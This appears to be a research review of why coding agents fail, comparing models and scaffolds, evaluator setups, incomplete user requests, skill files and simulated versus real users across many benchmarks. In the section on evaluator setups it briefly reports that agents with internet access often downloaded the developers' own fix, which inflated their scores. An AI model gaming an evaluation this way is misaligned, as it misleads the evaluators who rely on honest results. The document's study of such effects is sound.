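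VitaBench simulates services such as deliveries and travel bookings. The researchers switched off the scaffolds' own tools, so agents could act only through functions that the benchmark provided. At least 98% of runs in every pairing finished properly. The choice of scaffold made little difference, which is unsurprising given how little the scaffolds had left to do.

Even within one benchmark, the setup can affect which scaffold scores higher. AgentSkillOS gives agents a library of skills to choose from. With 200 skills in the library, MiniMax M3 scored 93 in OpenCode and 85 in Pi CLI. With 900 skills, most of them irrelevant, it scored 64 in OpenCode and 90 in Pi CLI.

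OpenCode did best overall in this experiment and stayed first when the researchers left out any one model or benchmark, but second place was less stable.

### Is a change of scaffold larger than a rerun?

Most comparisons of scaffolds run each pairing of model and scaffold only once, so they can't separate the scaffold's effect from chance. Liu and Han reran their agents unchanged to estimate how much results vary by chance. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, using the same 45 long SWE-bench tasks as Zhang and colleagues and, for four of the models, the 447 other tasks that ran in their setup.

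On the long tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same agent also altered 13%, and changing the model altered 26%. Each scaffold scored highest with some models, but averaged over all seven models, the scaffolds showed no detectable difference. On the larger set, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

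A single run can easily mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that would have looked like a scaffold effect without the first run. Across both runs, no difference was significant. With 45 tasks, even a true difference of 13 points would be significant only about half of the time.

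Some pairings of model and scaffold stood out. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the long tasks.

The two studies' measurements seem to agree, although this finding looks hard to reconcile with the table of SWE-bench results above, where changing the scaffold moved Kimi K2.7's score by 38 points. In the one pairing that appears in both studies with the same model name, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode, Zhang and colleagues found a success rate of 22% and Liu and Han found 24%. The studies differ mainly in which pairings they include. Liu and Han did not test Kimi K2.7, MiniMax M3, Codex CLI or DeepAgents, which account for the largest gaps. This suggests that mature scaffolds are often interchangeable for models that work properly in all of them, but that some models do not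 work properly in every scaffold.

Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, found many more such cases among small models that a company can run on its own hardware. They tested three of these models in six scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each model solved 28 to 44 more tasks in its best scaffold than in its worst. The researchers ran two of the scaffolds, both older designs, without their usual testing stages. Excluding those two reduces the difference for GLM-4.7-Flash from 28 tasks to 9, but it is still 41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 32 for Devstral-Small, far too large to be due to chance.

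Zhao and colleagues also observe that, with each model, the six scaffolds together solved 10 to 16 more tasks than the best single scaffold. Six attempts in one scaffold would also solve more tasks than one attempt, so this doesn't show that different scaffolds are good at different tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, MiniMax M3 in OpenCode solved 63% of the long SWE-bench tasks in an average run, but 82% in at least one of four runs.

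### Cost and the manner of failure

Changing the scaffold can change the cost of a task without changing the success rate. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 28 agents 100 large changes to make to systems such as Python and Kubernetes. Claude Opus 5 completed 14 of them in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, but the average cost per task was $15.30 in Claude Code and $43.60 in mini-SWE-agent. Success depended more on the model than on the scaffold. The relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the share of each change that agents completed averaged 62% across models in the same scaffold and 24% across scaffolds with the same model.

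Liu and Han traced differences in cost to the instructions and tool descriptions that the scaffold sends with every step, the history it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. The instructions and tool descriptions come to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent, where it took 141 steps, than in Claude Code, where it took 104. With Opus 5.5, the costs of the three scaffolds were within 10% of one another.

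Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a much larger gap. They ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a scaffold called Goose, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. (Their separate count of solved runs implies a maximum of 10.)

The 40-fold figure is somewhat doubtful. Goose's reported total averages roughly 500 to 700 tokens per turn. An agent normally sends its instructions, tool descriptions and history to the model every turn, and the instructions and tool descriptions alone take 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, which has only one tool. Goose's count therefore probably leaves out much of what it sent. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely reasons for the gap. Large gaps do occur, however. Zhao and colleagues recorded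 tokens the same way for all their scaffolds and still found differences of more than 20-fold per solved task.

How agents failed also varied by scaffold. With both models, OpenHands submitted wrong solutions more often than the other two scaffolds, while Goose tended to stop without submitting a solution. Some of this pattern comes from the experiment's rules. All three scaffolds had a 15-minute time limit, but Goose and OpenHands also had a limit of 40 turns, so long runs in OpenCode could fail only by running out of time. Peng and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced no analysable transcript on 49 of 100 tasks in OpenCode, mainly because of timeouts, and on at most two in any other scaffold.

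### Separate scores for models and scaffolds

Buyers and developers might like one number for a model and another for a scaffold. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate both with item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on a common scale. In their version, the probability that model $m$ in scaffold $s$ solves task $j$ is

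$$P(y_{msj}=1)=\sigma(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\theta_s$ is the scaffold's ability and $\beta_j$ is the task's difficulty. If the two abilities add up to exactly the difficulty, the agent has a 50% chance. A scaffold that is better by 0.5 raises this to 62%. On an easy task where the agent already succeeds 95% of the time, the same improvement raises its chance only to 97%.

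This makes it possible to combine leaderboards. Leaderboards rarely include the same agents, but they often share models or scaffolds, which the formula can use to link the results. It can also predict how a new pairing will perform, provided that the model and the scaffold have each appeared in some other pairing. If a model has only run in one scaffold, and that scaffold has run no other model, there is no way to divide the credit between them.

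The formula assumes that a scaffold adds the same amount of ability whichever model it runs. A scaffold that beats another with one model should therefore beat it with every model. The results from Zhao and colleagues don't fit that assumption. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands solved 63 tasks and SWE-agent solved 22, but with GLM-4.7-Flash, OpenHands solved 42 and SWE-agent solved 51. SWE-agent's lead with GLM-4.7-Flash might be due to chance, but the formula predicts a large lead for OpenHands there.

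Ge and colleagues test the assumption by holding back some results and predicting them. They compare the formula with the standard method, which gives each agent a single ability score, and they also predict results for unseen pairings. They measure how reliably the predictions rank successes above failures. Predictions can do well on this measure just by reflecting which models are strong and which tasks are easy, even if they are badly wrong about a few pairings. The scores are therefore useful for forecasting, but an evaluator who wants to know why a particular agent failed still has to try the model in another scaffold.

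### When the evaluator's setup causes the failure

Evaluators' choices can also make an agent fail, including choices about elicitation, the effort they put into prompts, tools and compute to bring out what a model can do. Liu and Han cite a benchmark study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with minimal software connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full version. An evaluator who had tested only the minimal version would have blamed the agent for a problem in the connecting software.

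Time limits cause failures that depend on the speed of the machine. When Liu and Han ran models on their own server, each step took about twice as long in Claude Code as in the other scaffolds because of how Claude Code used the server's cache, so they gave it a longer time limit. With equal limits, some of its runs might have failed for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning or the scaffold's design. Memory and processor limits can also cause failures like these, as they did on eight of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

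An agent that runs out of time might still have failed with more. Nine of OpenCode's runs with Qwen3.8-27B on the long tasks hit the time limit, and six of those failed. When Liu and Han repeated the test with a much longer limit, no runs timed out, but the number of successes changed by only one. Raising the limit on response length seemed to help more. On 73 tasks where responses had been cut off, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

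Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs that fail because of a broken server or container. Liu and Han exclude them, Peng and colleagues repeat them, and Vats and Golev count them as failures. Each of Vats and Golev's agents lost one task in 50 this way. Internet access, by contrast, can inflate scores. In early runs that allowed it, Liu and Han found that 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the developers' own fix, so they discarded those runs.

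Users of commercial agents face a similar problem outside evaluations, because a developer can change the scaffold without changing the model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, report that popular scaffolds get more than two new versions a day. They found no significant improvement across 35 consecutive versions of one scaffold with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled. Liu and Han ran Opus 5 with a year-old version of Claude Code, which came within one task of the current version on the long tasks. Most updates therefore probably have little effect on success rates, but one faulty release could still make an unchanged model seem worse.

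### What "the model cannot do this" means

A success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do it in the setup the evaluator tried. On the same ClawMark tasks, Kimi K2.7 earned full marks in 10% of its attempts in OpenCode, but in none of its 400 attempts in Pi CLI or its 400 in Codex CLI. By the usual statistical rule, 400 failures in a row put the true success rate below about 1%, but only for the setup in which they occurred.

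A claim about what a model cannot do is more convincing if the evaluator has tried several scaffolds, checked that the runs finished properly, and raised any limits the runs kept hitting. It also helps to test a change in settings in more than one scaffold. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers, its success rate on the long tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the other two scaffolds. With so few tasks, some of that difference may be due to chance.

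In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. A poor match between one model and its scaffold is unlikely to explain why all six fell short, but the cause could still be something their runs had in common, such as unclear instructions or a lack of background knowledge that the staff take for granted. Epoch can use the result to decide whether to hand over the work now, with its current setup, but it would need further tests to learn whether the models could do the work with a better one.

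## How much depends on what the user writes?

An operator can also cause a failure by leaving something out of the request. Experiments that vary the request suggest that missing information does more damage than clumsy wording. Whether to blame the operator for the omission depends partly on whether the agent could have found the missing information or asked for it.

### What a request can lack

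Take the earlier request to "fix the bug that lets people log in with an empty password". Suppose the company also has old door scanners that are designed to log in without a password and have to keep working. Nothing in the repository mentions them, so an agent working alone cannot discover that they exist. If it rejects every empty password, it will lock the scanners out.

The user also doesn't say which file contains the login code. The agent can search the repository for it and, if the search fails, ask the user.

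Or the operator might have written "make the login thing stop taking blanks". That is clumsier, but it contains the same information.

Whose failure it is when the run goes wrong depends on what people expect of an agent.

| What the request lacks | If the agent need only follow the request | If it should investigate but not interrupt | If it should investigate and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door scanners | Operator | Operator | Agent, if it had reason to suspect a gap and didn't ask |
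| The location of the login code | Operator | Agent | Agent |
| Standard wording | Operator, if the words have another reasonable meaning | Agent, if the code makes the meaning clear | Agent, if a question would have made it clear |

The main argument for telling agents not to interrupt is that questions take up the operator's time, and an agent that asked about everything would save nobody any work. The argument for letting them ask is that a wrong guess can do far more harm than a question. But an agent can ask only about gaps it has some reason to suspect. Nobody would think to ask about door scanners, though a careful engineer might ask whether anything relies on empty passwords.

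The agent also needs someone who can answer its questions. Most benchmarks provide no one, so the agent cannot discover a fact that a user could have supplied in one sentence. Evaluators should fault an agent for not asking only if they gave it a way to ask.

### Information or wording?

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied why beginners struggle to get working programs from language models. They used 1,749 prompts from 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw a few tests and described a function that would pass them. The model received the description but not the tests.

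One task was to total a grocery bill. A student explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add them up and apply the tax. For one test this gives 15.4401, but the expected result was 15.44. The student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the next program passed.

To measure the effect of wording, the researchers replaced references to 12 programming concepts with terms that other students had used, leaving the rest of each prompt unchanged. Two Llama 3.1 models then wrote programs from the old and new versions. Replacing students' odd terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the results. Some swaps in the other direction made them worse, such as "set" for "list" or "print" for "return". But these swaps changed the content of the request as well as its style, because a set differs from a list and printing a value is not the same as returning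 it.

The evidence on the information in the prompt is less direct. Experienced teachers listed the facts, or "clues", that a prompt for each task should contain. Students' last prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they had every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Nobody added or removed clues at random, so students may have left out more of them on harder tasks. The teachers also chose the clues partly by looking at successful prompts, so some of the association comes from how the clues were chosen.

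The students' edits strengthen the case that results depend on what the user writes. Some students got stuck in a cycle, changing their prompts and getting the same wrong results again. They eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the other students. Most edits made during these cycles added no new clue. Of the 44 attempts that escaped a cycle, 33 did so by adding a clue or giving more detail about an existing one.

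The 40% also matters for attribution because an omission does not always cause a failure. A model can sometimes fill the gap, for example from an informative function name. Some of these successes are not good evidence of that, though, because the students had put the expected answers in the prompt. A current coding agent that could read the tests would probably have worked out the rounding rule from them.

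### Replaying prompts on another model

People also change how they write when they get a better model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this contributes to the results. The researchers randomly assigned 1,893 people to versions of the image generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, without telling them which, and asked them to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts. They then ran each group's prompts on both models. The table shows how similar the images were to the target, relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

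| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The total gain is small, about 0.19 standard deviations. Jahani and colleagues divide it by changing the model first. If $Q(m,p)$ is the average similarity for model $m$ with prompts $p$, and $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, then

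$$Q(3,p_3)-Q(2,p_2)=\underbrace{[Q(3,p_2)-Q(2,p_2)]}_{\text{model: }0.0084}+\underbrace{[Q(3,p_3)-Q(3,p_2)]}_{\text{prompts: }0.0079}$$

If the model changes first, the model and the prompts each account for about half of the gain (they miss the total slightly because of rounding). The design is crossed, however, so the split depends on the order. If the prompts change first, they add 0.0020 and the model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives the model about 70% and the prompts about 30%. The even split is still the right one for a firm that wants to know what it would lose by upgrading the model while its staff kept their old prompts. The estimate is rough, because the gain from prompts was only moderately significant (p = 0.024) and the 0.0020 may well be zero.

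A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it. The rewriting removed 58% of the gain. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, and the users had no way of knowing. A coding scaffold that expands or summarises requests could cause the same kind of failure, and anyone who looked only at the operator's message would miss it.

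### Capable models, incomplete messages

A model's performance on a complete description can be a poor guide to how it does with ordinary users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

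Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, a lower rate than the control group's.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations. In the rest, users had no correct suggestion from the model to work with, which accounts for roughly 25 percentage points of the lost accuracy. More than 30 further points were lost because users left correct suggestions out of their final answers. These omissions are partly understandable, since only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct.

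Incomplete messages explain part of the earlier loss. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made errors. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The difference in wording may have caused this, or the model might have given both answers to the same message on different occasions.

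The main lesson for coding agents is that a benchmark with complete instructions only measures how well an agent works with complete instructions. The loss seen with medical chatbots probably isn't the same size for coding agents, because a coding agent can read the repository and run the program, while a medical chatbot has only the patient's account. A coding agent also makes the change itself, so the user has fewer chances to lose a correct answer, though they can still reject a good patch or accept a bad one.

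Replaying prompts is also harder with agents. The image models treated every prompt separately, but in a coding session the user's second message responds to what the agent did after the first. Researchers therefore can't replay a recorded session word for word with a different agent, as *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026) points out. Only the opening request stays comparable, unless a simulated user writes the rest.

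### Letting the agent ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Agents worked from the full descriptions, from shortened ones with nobody to ask, or from shortened ones with a simulated user who had the full text. The researchers required agents with a simulated user to ask questions, because the agents rarely did otherwise.

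Asking clarifying questions raised success rates by up to 74% compared with working from the shortened text alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. A separate test measured whether models could tell a complete description from an incomplete one, which an agent must do to ask only when necessary. Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 84%, and no other model did well. All of these models are now old.

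The experiment may overstate how much vague descriptions from real users hurt an agent's results. GPT-4o wrote the shortened descriptions, and they left out more than real people's vague descriptions usually do, particularly code snippets and error messages. However, some models had an advantage they wouldn't have on new problems. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled the gaps correctly from what it already knew, perhaps because it had seen the projects in training.

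The simulated user could also say which files needed changing, although an agent can find that out for itself. Sonnet 4 solved 67% of the problems where it obtained this information and 61% of the others. For DeepSeek-V2, the figures were 13% and 5%. The two groups contain different problems, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a missing file name matters less to a model that searches well. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had the file names, and its transcripts show it getting them from the user and then searching the repository anyway.

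Real descriptions often lack details that an agent could recover. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that, of 112 SWE-bench problems that human annotators had marked as badly underspecified, 65% lacked information about the error. The agent can run the program and read the error message if the description explains how to trigger the bug; otherwise, it may have to ask the user.

However, agents don't always look in the repository for missing information. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares transcripts with a list of points that an agent should establish before it writes code. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all did best on what the user wanted and the scope of the change. They did worse on facts about the code. Averaged over six models, Claude Code covered 54% of the points about code structure and Codex covered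 42%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since a model can consider something without writing it down. Much of the information about the code is in the repository, so the operator could often reasonably expect the agent to find it.

Evaluators can settle whether an agent should ask for missing information by instructing it to ask. *ClarEval* (2026) removes the goal or necessary constraints from coding tasks, leaving requests such as "Write a function to process them." It also instructs the agent to ask questions if a request is ambiguous or lacks critical details. An agent that guesses instead has disobeyed its instructions, whether or not agents have a general duty to ask.

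### Did the agent understand the answers?

An agent that asks about missing requirements can still fail if it misunderstands the reply. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests understanding separately from coding. Its 100 tasks come from software jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and, before starting work, may question a simulated client who knows all the requirements. A supervising model checks the client's replies for accuracy.

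When the questions end, the researchers save the conversation and start two runs from it. In one, the agent writes the software, which must pass every test. In the other, it answers about five questions on what the client wants. Keeping the runs separate prevents a question such as "which cancellations qualify for a refund?" from revealing to the agent writing the software that refunds have conditions.

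OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions. Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and scored 84%. Across nine models, understanding correlated with building working software (0.89), though more capable models might simply be better at both.

The two results help narrow down the cause of a failure. If the agent describes a requirement correctly but the software violates it, missing information is an unlikely explanation. If the agent gets the requirement wrong, the conversation should show whether it failed to ask or misread the answer. Some uncertainty remains because the agent may interpret the same conversation differently in separate runs.

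Clients can't always say everything at the start, either. In the real conversations behind these tasks, on average, 69% of the requirements missing from the opening request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. The rest came later, so even an agent that asked good questions on the first day might not have learned about them.

### One long request or several short ones?

The timing of information can matter even when the total is the same. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes an experiment that split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%, and it dropped even with only two turns. Models that made a mistake early on tended not to recover. An evaluator who read all the user's messages together would find nothing missing, because the user had supplied everything by the end of the conversation.

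A newer experiment with coding agents suggests the opposite. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks that extend existing software, and tests 12 models on it in Claude Code. The agents completed 40.3% of tasks when the user gave all the requirements in the opening request, 51.6% when the user revealed the same requirements in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported errors along the way.

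The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. In the 2025 conversations, the first message did not contain enough information to solve the problem, and a model that answered anyway had to abandon its answer later. Each FeatureLoop request describes something the agent can build and test before the next one arrives. The agent also gets a new working session for every request, but only one session for the complete specification, so some of the 11-point gain may come from extra working time. Giving agents the complete specification and several sessions would help separate the two effects. The FeatureLoop models are also more than a year newer.

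### Had the user already said it?

In a long session, people can easily disagree about whether the user mentioned a requirement before the agent missed it. FeatureLoop keeps a record that settles this. In one task, which extends the drawing program Excalidraw, the user first asks for a menu with an option to create a connected shape, then for the menu to create the shape and its connector, and then for the connector to reroute when someone drags a shape.

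Before sending each request, the benchmark runs tests on the agent's current program and leaves out anything that already works. Let $Q_i$ be the set of requirements introduced by stage $i$, and let $Z_g(W)$ be 1 if program $W$ passes the tests for requirement $g$ and 0 if it doesn't. A failed test counts as an error only if the requirement is already in the set:

$$Z_g(W)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad g\in Q_i$$

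If $g$ belongs to a later stage, the failed test only means that the user still has to ask for it. A connector that doesn't move when someone drags a shape is therefore a missing feature at the second stage and an error from the third stage on.

This works only if the user's messages state what the tests check. Reviewers went through each conversation turn by turn, ran a reference solution at every stage, and checked that each test followed from the required behaviour. They also examined trial runs by four models. Only 61 of 123 candidate tasks made it into the benchmark.

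To examine whether a good agent would have anticipated the user's next request, the researchers audited all 147 later requirements. Annotators read the earlier messages and wrote down up to three likely next steps, then compared them with the real one. Coding agents did the first round of labelling, and one of the researchers reviewed every item. The earlier messages pointed in the right direction for 42 requirements, but they settled the exact behaviour well enough to make building it early a low risk for only 16 of those. Another 85 depended on a new direction or on information that the agent did not yet have.

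The Excalidraw task has examples of both a clearly implied requirement and a weakly implied one. A menu that offers to create a shape should obviously create one, so an agent that built only the menu left its job unfinished. The annotators thought the earlier messages only weakly suggested the rerouting, and their label for it is the only one of the 147 in which they had low confidence.

The results fit the audit. On 45 of the tasks, at least one requirement depended on new information. When the user gave staged requests without error reports, the agents' first delivery met all the final requirements in none of the 540 runs on those tasks and in 14 of the 192 runs on the other 16. A benchmark that sent only the opening request but tested all the final requirements would have recorded hundreds of failures from which we could learn almost nothing about the models.

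Once the user had supplied new information, agents implemented it correctly on the first try 77% of the time. Feng and colleagues also labelled the causes of all 263 runs that still failed after staged requests and error reports. In only 13 (5%) had the agent left out something the user had asked for. Much more often, the agent tried to build the feature but got its behaviour wrong (70), broke the program (69) or failed to connect the new code to the part people use (57). By then the user had worked through every stage, so missing information is unlikely to explain many of these failures. But there is no label for an unclear message or a faulty test, so if the reviewers missed any such defects when they selected the tasks, the resulting failures are counted as the agent's.

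### When standing instructions cause the failure

Operators can give agents instructions outside the request. Many scaffolds load a file of standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. Agents can also use skills, which are packages of instructions, usually built around a SKILL.md file, that an agent opens when it judges them relevant. Researchers have recently run several experiments on skills.

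Skills can help a great deal. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, turned records of earlier runs into skills and gave them to agents. On Terminal-Bench 2, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59% of the time without help, 75% with skills based on successful runs, and 52% with skills based on failed runs.

The form of the instructions mattered more here than wording did in the students' prompts. When the agent received cleaned-up records of the same successful runs instead of skills, its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was only 45%. The records include a lot of irrelevant exploration that skills leave out. On Terminal-Bench-Pro, however, the records and the skills did about equally well (73% and 75%), and both beat the agent's 54% without either.

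Jiang and colleagues also labelled a sample of runs by how the agent used its instructions. In about 66% of the skill cases, the skill kept the agent to a reliable procedure, for example by listing steps to take and things to check. The skill mainly supplied missing facts in fewer than 5% of cases. But these skills came from agents' own experience. A file written by someone who knew about the door scanners could supply the fact that the request lacked.

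Knowledge of a particular user seems to add little. Huang and colleagues created skills from developers' past conversations with coding agents and tested them on other tasks from the same developers, with a language model playing the developer. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol scored an average of 65.3 out of 100 with no skill, 67.6 with the developer's own skill, 67.8 with another developer's and 68.4 with a general skill based on all the developers. The gain from the general skill was statistically significant, unlike the gain from the developer's own skill, but the two scores differ by less than a point.

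Skills can also make an agent fail. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode on two benchmarks and changed only the skill. They applied the but-for test to an instruction file by looking for tasks that the agent failed with one skill but passed with no skill or a different one. After discarding doubtful and duplicate cases, they were left with 125 failures.

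Few of these failures came from obviously irrelevant skills. In 86 cases, the skill suited the topic but led the agent to omit a required part of the task or get it wrong. In 24, the agent put its output in the wrong place, which could happen if a skill names a folder that only another project uses. In 13, the skill didn't match the software environment. Skills also made some successful runs much more expensive, most often because the agent treated a checklist as mandatory and spent a long time on unnecessary checks.

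The evidence that skills caused the 125 failures is weaker for 87 of them, because the successful run used a different skill and the agent might also have failed with no skill at all. In the other 38, the agent passed without a skill. Each comparison also uses single runs, and a search through thousands of possible pairs will turn up some in which one run passed and the other failed by chance. The researchers read the transcripts to confirm each case, but several runs with and without the skill would be better evidence.

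Many of the skills came from public websites, and an operator who installs one may never have read it closely. If the skill sends the agent's output to the wrong folder, the fault could lie with the skill's author, with the operator, or with the agent for not noticing that the skill conflicted with the request. An evaluator who doesn't record which instruction files the agent loaded will probably blame the model.

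## Can simulated users replace real ones?

Several of the experiments on incomplete requests used a simulated user, a language model that plays the operator. In 2026, two studies replaced the simulated user with real people on customer-service tasks. Agents usually succeeded less often with real people, and in the study that assigned blame, far more of the failures were the user's fault than with simulated users.

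Simulated users are attractive mainly because they cost less than real ones. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) report spending about $40 in total to run one conversation on each of 279 customer-service tasks, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. People need about ten minutes for a task of this kind, so the full set would take them more than 40 hours. A simulated user can also attempt the same task eight times without learning from earlier attempts, and it gives every agent being compared an operator with the same goal and knowledge.

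### How a simulated user works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to play the customers of a shop and an airline. GPT-4 receives an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. The instruction describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its use of the shop's database. When the customer has finished, GPT-4 outputs a stop marker. The grader then checks whether the database is in the one correct final state and whether the agent's replies included the right figures.

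The simulated customer's wording varies from run to run. Yao and colleagues set randomness to zero for the agent's model and kept it high for the customer's, so much of the variation between runs probably starts with the customer's wording. GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks in an average run, but fewer than 25% of the tasks were completed in every one of eight runs. Real customers vary their wording too, so it is fair to count this inconsistency against the agent, as long as the simulated customer follows its instructions.

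Simulated users can't always replace real ones. τ²-bench gives its simulated customer a list of what it knows and doesn't know, and instructs it to wait for the agent to ask for specific information and never to invent any. Some tasks add a persona, such as a patient office administrator or an anxious retired librarian. In a new set of telecom tasks, the customer also has a mock phone, so a question about airplane mode has a definite answer. Reviewers still found simulator errors that made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail conversations and 6% of telecom conversations. GPT-4.1 failed about 26% of the retail tasks, so the simulated customer may have caused nearly half of its failures there.

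Barres and colleagues also removed the simulated customer, giving the agent a written summary of each telecom problem and control of the phone. The success rate rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Serious simulator errors are probably too rare in the telecom tasks to explain these gains, so most of the difference seems to come from having to work through another party. The difference could still reflect poor guidance from the agent or a customer who followed good guidance badly.

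### The same agent with real people

For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks. The participants were in nine groups, most of about 40 people, defined by country and, for Americans, by age and dialect. The agent was always GPT-4o. The researchers ran every task five times with a simulated user and chose 18, three at each possible success rate from 0% to 100%. Each participant did four tasks, using instructions from which the researchers had removed names and personality cues.

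Average success on these tasks was 50% with simulated users, by design, and 45% with American participants. The differences were larger, and in opposite directions, when tasks were grouped by their simulated success rate. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. Some of this is chance, because an agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row. A new set of simulated runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

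The agent succeeded 51% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a single simulated customer cannot match both groups. The difference was significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

The researchers then read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible for each failure. The table gives the percentages, with counts in parentheses.

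| Source of the failure | Simulated users | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% (22) | 24.5% (11) |
| User | 40.0% (18) | 62.2% (28) |
| Both | 2.2% (1) | 11.1% (5) |
| Other | 8.9% (4) | 2.2% (1) |

An evaluator who relied on the simulated conversations would conclude that improving the agent was the best way to prevent failures, but the conversations with real people point to users' mistakes and misunderstandings.

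### Could the reversal be an artefact?

With 45 failures in each group, the 24-point difference in the agent's share has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 44 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The labels are a bigger concern because the researchers assigned them by hand and don't report how often two labellers agreed, or any attempt to hide which conversations involved real people. A person's terse or muddled message may look more like a mistake than a simulator's polished one, even if both contain the same information.

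The standard for blaming the user also matters a great deal. When Yao and colleagues examined 40 failures by GPT-4o on the retail tasks, they blamed the agent for 36 and faulty user instructions for the other four. In one of the 36, the agent recommended the wrong lamp and the simulated customer accepted it without checking its features. They counted this as the agent's failure, though they also mention it as a limitation of the simulator. With simulated users, Yao and colleagues assigned the agent 90% of the blame, while Seshadri and colleagues assigned it 49%. The tasks and the simulator model differ somewhat, but this gap is larger than the one between simulated and real users.

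The tasks probably explain less, because both sets of failures come from the same 18 tasks and the researchers matched the sets on difficulty. However, they measured difficulty with simulated users, and each difficulty level contains three tasks, so the two sets could still contain different mixtures of tasks.

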